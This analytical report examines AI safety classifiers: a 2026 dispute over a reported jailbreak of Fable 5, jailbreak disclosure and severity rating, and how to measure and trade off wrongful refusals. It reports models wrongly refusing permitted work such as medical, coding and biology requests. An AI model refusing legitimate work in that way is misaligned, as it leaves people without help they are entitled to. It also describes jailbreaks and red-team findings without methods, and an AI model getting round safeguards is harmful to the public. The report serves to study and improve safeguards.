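The government's case rests largely on how Anthropic reacted. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued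 that if only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using that weapon, a way around them was hard to dismiss as minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Officials also had worries that predated the report. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, one of which the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House also acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.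 The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask, and it had done its job. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, said that the letter stretched powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard.

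That last argument serves the people making it, but it is hard to dismiss. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. Requiring perfect safeguards would therefore in effect prevent the public release of any capable model.

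On the technical evidence, the shutdown was out of proportion to the finding. The government had good reason to want quick action, since on June 12 it had little more than the developer's word that the jailbreak was minor. But it could have asked CAISI to run the comparison with other models and required a fix within days. Export controls also suited the problem poorly. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, the order would have cut off a French hospital's security team and left an American criminal with full access.

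Anthropic's position has a weakness too. The company first argued that the finding was too minor to justify pulling the model, then built a classifier that blocked it but also hindered ordinary programmers. On Anthropic's own later scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models offer is rated CJS-0. It would hardly come first in the queue, but political pressure moved it there.

### Who should do the rating

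The CJS scale might not have settled the argument in June. The Amazon finding rates CJS-0 according to Anthropic's test results, but belongs near the top of the scale according to Sacks's description. The difference depends on one comparison with other models, which was run by Anthropic, the company with the most to lose.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, see this as a general problem. Developers grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have a reason to grade low because they advertise how well their models withstand attack. A finding that one company treats as critical may barely interest another. Both authors have experience reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, and says that companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for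 repairs even when he has contacts there.

Some companies hardly rate jailbreak reports at all. OpenAI accepts jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons through a bounty programme, but participants sign a confidentiality agreement and don't see the grading criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe a jailbreak method there and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

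Legal risk may explain some of the silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overrides. For the longer term, they propose an outside body that would rate reports for the whole industry and pass them to every affected developer. Software security has had a similar coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988.

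Resilient Cyber also questions whether developers should own the scale others use to judge their models. It would prefer that a group such as OWASP own it. OWASP is a nonprofit that sets security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. So far, the industry has done this work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks.

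### Ranking wrongful refusals

Complaints about refusals go through the same early steps. Staff repeat the blocked request, find out which layer stopped it, and check whether the policy meant it to. They then have to decide which error to fix first, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta appears to have published a scale for doing so. The closest public measures score whole models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index can help a customer choose a model, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether the nurse's complaint matters more than the programmer's.

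A severity scale for wrongful refusals could start with the number of people affected, which staff would have to estimate from logs of similar blocks rather than from complaints. The scale would also need to cover what users lose if the answer comes late or not at all. A blocked "hello" delays many people by a few seconds, while a blocked question about an overdose affects few people, but a patient's life may depend on the answer.

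To judge the stakes, staff have to rely partly on what users say about themselves, and some users will exaggerate. Exaggeration matters less in triage than in decisions about access. If staff wrongly believe that a complaint came from a nurse, they may fix a minor fault too early, but they haven't given dangerous information to someone who might use it to poison people.

The scale would also have to account for alternatives by measuring how much worse off users are with the best source still open to them. Capability gain makes the same comparison for attackers. If several other models can do a task, blocking it on Fable stops no attacker and makes legitimate users switch models. A block withholds the most from both attackers and defenders when only Fable can do the task. The refusals that hurt defenders most will therefore tend to involve abilities close to those that developers most want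 to guard, and these refusals are the hardest to fix safely.

For the same reason, scoring for a faulty block shouldn't stop just because users have a good alternative, as it does for a jailbreak that provides no capability gain. If a faulty block makes 1,000 people a day each spend five minutes moving to another model, they lose more than 80 hours of work a day in total, even though they all get an answer.

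When there is no agreed measure, engineers tend to give wrongful refusals less time than jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after the Amazon report. It promised further refinement for the programmers whose debugging the classifier interrupts, but gave no date.

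## Turning reports into tests that count both errors

An engineer who loosens a classifier to let one blocked question through may also let through a harmful one that resembles it. To catch this, staff turn an accepted complaint into a set of harmless and harmful test prompts, and run all of them before and after every change. Companies already build tests from real failures. OpenAI drew its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from difficult conversations in real use, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. The model's system card also includes a test of factual errors in cases that users flagged.

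### From one complaint to a family of prompts

To turn the nurse's blocked question about the toxic dose of a painkiller into a test, staff would first replace anything that identifies the nurse or the patient, such as names, dates and the hospital, with invented details. Replacing these details is better than deleting them, because a prompt full of gaps no longer looks like the one the classifier blocked. Staff then run the cleaned version to check that the system still blocks it. If it doesn't, one of the replaced details may have caused the block, as personal information apparently did when Anthropic's older classifiers flagged résumés.

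Next, two people label the prompt separately, using the written policy. They may well disagree about the nurse's question, since Anthropic now allows many clinical questions but still blocks toxicology. If they do, the people who write the policy have to decide, and the prompt should stay out of the score until then. Recording whether the user had a legitimate need, whatever the policy requires, also helps, because policy labels alone can't show that the policy itself turns away the wrong people.

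Staff then write near-identical harmless and harmful versions. The harmless prompt asks how much of the painkiller is dangerous for an adult who may have taken too many tablets that morning. The harmful one asks how much of the same drug to stir into a similar adult's dinner without his noticing. A system that blocks both is probably reacting to the drug's name, and one that answers both is ignoring the purpose. A system passes only if it answers the harmless prompt and blocks the harmful one, so an engineer can't raise the score by making the safeguard looser or stricter across the board.

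A system can pass a single pair by luck, so staff vary the wording, the language, the attachments and what the users say about themselves. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), for example, found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt invoked legal authority, and cites a cybersecurity study in which stating authorisation also increased refusals. A nurse who adds "I work at a poison centre" could therefore make a refusal more likely. Refusals can also depend on which people a prompt mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, against about 9 percent of harmless prompts overall. Another Llama model refused a message whose writer said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

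Prompts close to the boundary are hard to write on request. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse, and asked another model to write them. That model produced usable questions 10 percent of the time when given a written description of what was wanted, and 70 percent of the time when given examples that Opus 5 had refused and others that it had always answered. Opus 5 itself succeeded 22.5 percent of the time when asked to write questions it would find hard. This suggests that a company's logs of blocked and answered requests are a better basis for writing such prompts than its policy document alone.

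Some of the prompts must never go into training. If the system trains on the nurse's question and all its rewordings, a later pass may only mean that it has memorised them. Staff should keep each complaint and its variants together in either the training set or the test set, because a random split puts near-copies in both. Similarly, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker that it did not use to produce training data. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model, which shows whether an old weakness has returned.

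An outside report can lead to a change within days. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, received early variants of its successor on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one variant that, with the classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The new variant without classifiers refused every request on the test. Users would not have noticed the gap, because the variants with full production safeguards had refused all along. SecureBio found it only because it tested the layers separately. However, a perfect score on the test that prompted the repair is weak evidence that the repair works more generally. The repair could be too narrow, or so broad that the model now refuses legitimate questions about screening. Checking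 for both errors requires new prompts that include requests for help evading screening and legitimate questions about it.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a company runs 20,000 harmless requests through its safeguards and they block 10, a measured false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. A different 20,000 requests would probably have produced a different count, so the company needs a 95 percent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 of 100 such tests. For rare events, the calculation usually uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts vary by chance. A count of 10 is compatible with a long-run average of 4.8 to 18.4 blocks per 20,000 requests, or about 0.02 to 0.09 percent. For a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that is between 2,400 and 9,200 wrongful blocks daily.

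Suppose an update cuts the count from 10 to 5. The interval for the new version runs from about 0.01 to 0.06 percent and overlaps heavily with the old one, so the improvement may be luck. The company would need about 94,000 requests for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true halving from 0.05 percent.

A team needs fewer test requests if it runs both versions of the safeguard on the same requests and looks only at those whose outcome changed. If the update allows six requests that were previously blocked and blocks no new ones, a result this one-sided would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

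A score of zero needs the same caution. When a test of *n* prompts produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A safeguard that allows all 250 harmless prompts in a test could still refuse up to about 1.2 percent of similar requests. If it also blocks all 200 harmful prompts, up to about 1.5 percent of similar harmful requests could still get through.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as comparable to the previous ChatGPT model on most kinds of disallowed content because the differences were not statistically significant. A small test can produce that result even when there is a real difference, because it has too few prompts to detect it.

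These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. The company can learn a lot about the nurse's question from a hundred rewordings of it, but little about the rest of medicine. Running the same prompts repeatedly also has limited benefit. In one of Jordan's experiments on Opus 5, running each of 60 prompts ten times instead of once narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. With ten runs per prompt, using 60 prompts instead of 10 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

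### Deciding what counts as a refusal

People can't read 20,000 answers for every update, so they usually use a program to identify the refusals. The simplest programs search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". OR-Bench, a large public test from 2024, included a detector of this kind that worked only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* extended it to French and German with phrases that models had used in those languages, because translations of the English phrases might not match the models' wording.

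A classifier trained to spot harmful text is the wrong tool for measuring over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3, Meta's model for spotting such text, would correctly label a polite refusal of a harmless question "safe", so the needless refusal would go uncounted. In a trial on versions of Google's Gemma, LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did in models that had received further training.

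General-purpose language models are more flexible judges, but their results depend on the labels they can choose from. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a judge that sorted answers into refusing, hedging and engaging. Claude models appeared to refuse few of 100 dangerous requests because the judge counted directing the person to support services, as they often did, as engaging. Those answers did not give the harmful help. The same judge might also pass an answer that tells the nurse to ring a poison centre but leaves out the dose.

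Jordan's scheme handles such cases better. It distinguishes full compliance, partial compliance, refusal and requests for clarification, and uses two judges from companies other than the tested model's developer. In a check of 100 answers, a human reader agreed with the judges in 91 percent of the cases where the judges agreed with each other. In seven of the eight cases where the reader disagreed with their shared verdict, the judges saw a refusal or partial refusal and the reader saw compliance.

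That accuracy is good enough to compare models that refuse a quarter of the prompts, but far too low for the 0.05 percent rate in the worked example. A judge that wrongly reports a refusal in 1 percent of cases would add about 200 false alarms to the 10 real blocks, so staff have to read every reported refusal themselves.

Classifier blocks are easier to count because the API returns a code with them. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, recorded 3,696 refusals this way, each with Anthropic's stated reason. A few of these responses contained some text from before the block, so a program that looked only for empty answers would have missed them.

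### Public tests since 2023

In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. It was well suited to the models of the time, which often refused because of a single word, as with the question about killing a Python process. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, using language models to rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious, in ten categories. They also picked out about 1,000 especially hard prompts and added about 600 harmful ones, so that a model couldn't get a perfect result by answering everything.

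In August 2026, Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The older over-refusal tests were close to saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that their scores hardly differ. But Opus 5's classifier still blocked 17.4 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent.

A model can also learn to recognise prompts that depend on alarming words without getting better at judging purpose. Results on one test also poorly predict results on another. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 1.6 percent of XSTest's. The European model Teuken refused more on XSTest (11.1 percent) than on OR-Bench (4.6 percent).

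People also dispute the labels. Al Hasan and Biswas reproduce an XSTest prompt that asks for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. They treat a refusal as safe and a list of reasons as unsafe, but a student preparing for a debate might have an honest use for that list. Some researchers remove prompts before using a test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and a hand-filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts, so its rates are not directly comparable with results on the full sets.

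ORFuzz (2025) applies fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program generates many varied inputs to find the ones that cause failures. This keeps up with new models better than a fixed list of prompts, but someone still has to confirm that the generated prompts are harmless. Other tests from 2025 and 2026 cover subjects and media that earlier ones left out.

One of these, *AOR-Bench* (2026), tests speech requests to models that take audio as input, and measures both wrongful and correct refusals. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of the harmless requests and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 percent. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell for every model. Changing the system prompt had inconsistent effects. An instruction to scrutinise requests made some models refuse more, while others refused about as often or less,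 so a score for one of these models means little unless the system prompt is reported with it.

*RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research and is closer to the complaints about Fable 5. It compares 19 models and, before the main test, gives each one 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95 percent of the time, including all four Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Another seven refused between 9 and 73 percent of the time. Without these control prompts, a model that rarely refuses anything would appear best at recognising legitimate research. Fifteen prompts are enough to identify such a model, though far too few to rank the cautious ones.

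### Tests drawn from real traffic

Besides public tests, which reflect what researchers imagine users will ask, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests based on real user requests. To measure wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, the company sampled relevant traffic from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model then applied the written policy to decide which sessions were purely defensive, such as patching a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Anthropic compared how much of this work each model's safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the higher rate to a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

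A related test covers the search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic took the sample from traffic picked out by its linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and split it by whether the user was searching source code or a compiled binary. A compiled binary is the machine-readable form of a program, which outsiders can obtain without the source code. Fable 5.1 is supposed to allow searches of source code, because the people doing them are more often defenders, and to block searches of binaries, which attackers do more often. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search binaries for innocent reasons, but under this policy blocking them counts as a success.

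Traffic of this kind includes the long sessions, pasted logs and half-explained tasks of real work, which hand-written prompts rarely include. But it also has gaps. Requests that the probes miss never enter the vulnerability sample. Programmers who had already left because of the older models' safeguards can't appear in either test. And a language model supplies the labels, so the tests miss any mistake it shares with the classifier.

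For the behaviour of the model itself, Anthropic relies on a set of prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, from Arabic to Russian. It reports over-refusal on the harmless prompts and a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model responds without helping. Anthropic measured both through the API with no system prompt, and again on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a long set of standing instructions applies:

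| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, but it also gave the most harmful answers of the four models. On claude.ai, the standing instructions made up for most of this. For every 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, they prevented about 486 harmful answers and caused 34 needless refusals. How favorable this trade-off is depends on how common harmful requests are. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same instructions cause about 70 needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevent.

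Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Many such answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it grades this test strictly on purpose. Someone who works in a needle exchange would probably label some of these answers as good, which would lower the harmful-answer rate without any change to the model.

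The rates are close to 0 and 100 percent partly because these prompts are clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Longer conversations are harder. To test them, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user over many turns. When the conversations were about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60 percent of them on the API and 94 percent on claude.ai. The API figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so it doesn't show a clear difference between Fable 5.1 and any of the other models.

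### What happens with the classifiers switched on

The rates in the table do not reflect the effect of the classifiers, because Anthropic ran these tests without the finished product's extra safeguards. Those safeguards prompted most of the complaints in 2026, so a user of Fable 5.1 could meet far more refusals than a rate of 0 or 0.34 percent suggests.

Researchers testing Claude on quite different skills have run into the classifiers by accident. *EnigmaForge* (2026) gives models puzzles in which the question is hidden in a story. A content filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got an answer, the model scored between 0.91 and 1, so the puzzles were well within its abilities. The filter had blocked the older Fable 5 on 206 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra was not blocked at all. Blocking on these puzzles therefore got much worse from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, although Anthropic's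 tests on defensive coding show the opposite trend.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports much the same for medicine. On a rare-disease diagnosis test, all but a few of Fable 5's answers were blocked before the model had written anything, while GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none. This was in July 2026, when Anthropic was still deliberately blocking almost all biology, so many of these blocks were correct by its definition.

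Puzzles and rare diseases are a tiny part of what people ask about, so these figures don't measure how often everyday requests are blocked either. They are still a reason to run every family of test prompts twice, once on the model alone and once on the complete product, and to record which layer stopped each request. The first run guides whoever retrains the model, and the second is closer to what the nurse will see.

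OpenAI also runs its main safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, to make sure that the model is sound by itself. Astra's reported improvement on both errors comes from these tests, so, like Anthropic's rates, it doesn't reflect the classifiers' effect. But in biology, Astra refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, with or without the classifiers.

Jordan's screening allows a rough comparison with Google's models. Leaving aside the set of clearly harmful prompts, Jordan took each request that a model had refused, sent it four more times, and counted the requests that the model then sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Out of about 7,000 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 105 and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 9, Opus 5 had 30, and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 had 144. These counts measure inconsistency more than error. They leave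 out classifier blocks and requests that a model refuses every time, and they include some controversial requests that a company may want its model to decline. Still, any request on the list could lead to a complaint that staff fail to reproduce on the first try.

### Do safer models refuse more?

In 2024, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more of OR-Bench's harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of its harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the models was 0.878, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. This is very close to what we would expect if needless refusals were simply a consequence of making models safer.

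In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between needless refusals and harmful answers across 21 models. A perfect trade-off would have produced a correlation of −1, because they counted harmful answers rather than refused harmful requests. They conclude that safety has two separate dimensions, and that you can tell essentially nothing from a model's refusal rate about how easily it gives harmful help.

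The two studies covered different models. OR-Bench included the leading commercial systems of its time, from companies that had all invested heavily in safety training. The 2026 audit covers only open-weight models, many of them small or made for a particular language. Some often make both errors, which weakens any trade-off across the group. Airavata needlessly refused many prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

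They also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A model that tends to refuse anything suspicious scores high on both, so the method itself produces part of the strong correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas asked whether the answer was actually harmful, so they count a correction or a warning in response to a harmful request as safe, even if the model didn't refuse.

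An ordinary correlation, unlike a rank correlation, can depend heavily on a single extreme case, and Airavata's refusal rate is more than three times that of any other model in the audit. Excluding Airavata moves the correlation, recalculated from the paper's OR-Bench rates, from almost zero to about −0.4. A rank correlation that includes every model is about −0.3. Both suggest a weak trade-off, although with so few models either could be due to chance. "Almost none" therefore overstates how firmly the audit rules out a relationship.

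Its measurements of harm are also shaky. Two language models judged all the answers. Across the tested models, their estimates of needless refusal had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge found harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B ten times as often as the other did, 1.12 percent against 0.11 percent. Random error of this kind tends to pull any correlation towards zero. An author reviewed 50 cases in which the judges disagreed and reports siding with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels each time, so the review doesn't show which judge to trust.

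Even a perfect correlation across models would not show what happens when a company tunes one system. Models from different companies differ in their data, size and training methods, and a company with better methods can keep both error rates low. In the audit, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 percent of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of harmful ones, both lower rates than those of the similar-sized Llama-3-8B. Making Qwen more cautious could still cause it to refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike.

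Comparing Anthropic's four models on claude.ai reveals no clear trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests. Sonnet 5 refuses harmless requests most often but isn't the safest, while Fable 5.1 refuses them least often and is practically tied for safest. But when Anthropic adds the claude.ai instructions, each model gives fewer harmful answers and refuses more harmless requests.

Safety training can have the same side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject more harmful prompts can make it reject a disproportionate number of harmless ones that resemble them. *UpSafe°C* (2025) measured this on OR-Bench's hard prompts. One model fully refused 26.2 percent of them before safety training and 39.9 percent after ordinary training on example answers. With the paper's own method, it fully refused 30.1 percent, but it also partially refused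 many others. Full and partial refusals together came to 39.8 percent with the new method and 40.9 percent with ordinary training. Whether that is progress depends on how useful the partial answers are, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

Needless refusals can fall without harmful answers becoming more common. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, needless refusals on claude.ai fell from 0.59 to 0.34 percent, while the harmless response rate stayed at about 99.5 percent. But on the API, where needless refusals were already close to zero, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 3 to 5 percent in the same update.

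## Choosing how much harmless use to block

Tests can show how often a safety classifier makes each kind of error, but the company still has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. It does this mainly by setting the classifier's threshold. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each one from 0 to 1. Three possible thresholds might give these invented results:

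| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 1% | 97 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, from blocking nothing to blocking everything. It usually climbs steeply and then flattens, because blatant requests are easy to catch and the last few harmful ones look much like ordinary requests. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only two more harmful requests and blocks another 50,000 harmless ones.

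Precision is low at every threshold because harmful requests are rare. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier blocks about 50,000 harmless requests to catch 95 harmful ones. Even a much better classifier, with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, would block about 5,000 harmless requests, and its precision would be 1.9 percent. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent.

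Small tests can't measure rates this low. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on a few hundred invented prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were harmful. If there were 400 prompts, only about 100 were harmless, and finding no false positives among 100 prompts is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3 percent, or 300,000 wrongful blocks a day on the imaginary service.

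### When a block is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

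If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent. It should then block a request that is 99.98 percent likely to be harmless, because the remaining 0.02 percent is above that threshold.

The rule applies to each request, so an average over all blocked requests can mislead. At a threshold of 0.5, about 0.1 percent of the blocked requests are harmful, ten times the required probability. But of the 50,002 requests that the company blocks only because it lowered the threshold from 0.7, two are harmful, or 0.004 percent, so blocking them does more harm than good. If one wrongful block counts as 1 unit of loss, the total daily loss from both kinds of error is 205,000 units at a threshold of 0.9, 100,000 at 0.7 and 130,000 at 0.5. With no classifier,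 it would be 1 million.

Now suppose blocked users get a slightly worse answer from another model, so that a wrongful block does only a tenth as much harm. The totals become 200,500, 55,000 and 40,000 units, and the threshold of 0.5 now has the lowest total. Reducing the harm of each wrongful block therefore gives the company a reason to block twice as many harmless requests. Users as a group are better off by this accounting, though the additional people blocked may disagree.

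Monitoring after the answer can tolerate more false alarms than blocking can, because a wrongful flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't withhold anything from the user. The 1 percent false-positive rate of Claude's self-assessments, for example, would be hard to accept in a system that blocks requests. Zhang and colleagues also report that the self-assessments flag only 78 percent of all the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, but 94 percent of the high-priority ones. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harm it covers.

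The rule also requires a probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70 percent chance of harm, and with only 100 harmful requests in 10 million, a company has few examples for working out the actual chance. Developers can instead set the threshold by deciding how many wrongful blocks they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each one withstood attack.

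### Small rates in long sessions

A coding agent may call the model 100 times during one task. If each call has an independent 0.05 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block during the task is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9 percent. At 0.5 percent per call, it is 39 percent. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, a rate that would interrupt about 32 percent of these 100-call tasks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an early outside test, warns that when several agents work together, a single wrongful block can halt the whole session.

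Real calls aren't independent. A programmer who works on a virus database may be blocked all afternoon because every call includes the same files, while most other programmers are never blocked. Fewer sessions are therefore affected than the formula predicts, but each affected session is blocked much more often.

This also makes rates per session hard to compare with rates per request. Under the same independence assumption, blocks in 5 percent of sessions correspond to blocks on 0.05 percent of requests if each session has 100 requests, but 0.5 percent if each has ten.

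A long attack is also easier to catch, because the classifier has many chances to flag it. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. An attacker who needs only one answer is harder to stop. If a classifier catches 95 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through in 20 tries.

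### The safety margin

When a missed request can do this much damage, blocking some requests that are probably harmless can be the right decision. Anthropic does this with a safety margin, which blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. Anthropic can adjust the margin's width, and for Fable 5 it made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch.

The margin reduces misses because some harmful requests look almost harmless. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and when the margin is wide, they mostly reach harmless material that the company blocked as a precaution. Anthropic classes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. A universal jailbreak would get past a margin of any width.

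Making a safeguard visible can also require blocking more harmless use. When Anthropic made its hidden safeguard against frontier-model development visible, it warned that there would be more false positives for a while, according to the statement thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Launching Fable 5 with biology blocked

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for very risky biological research, and because models had become better at real scientific work.

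On the second concern, Anthropic judged in the model's system card that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It added that this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the model made up for missing expertise.

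The cost rule shows why a company might block a whole subject. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million daily requests concern biology, and these include 50 of the 100 harmful ones. A randomly chosen biology request then has a 0.05 percent chance of being harmful, five times the 0.01 percent at which blocking becomes worthwhile. The company should therefore block all biology requests unless its classifier can identify ones that are much safer than average. Anthropic needed more time to build a classifier that could do this.

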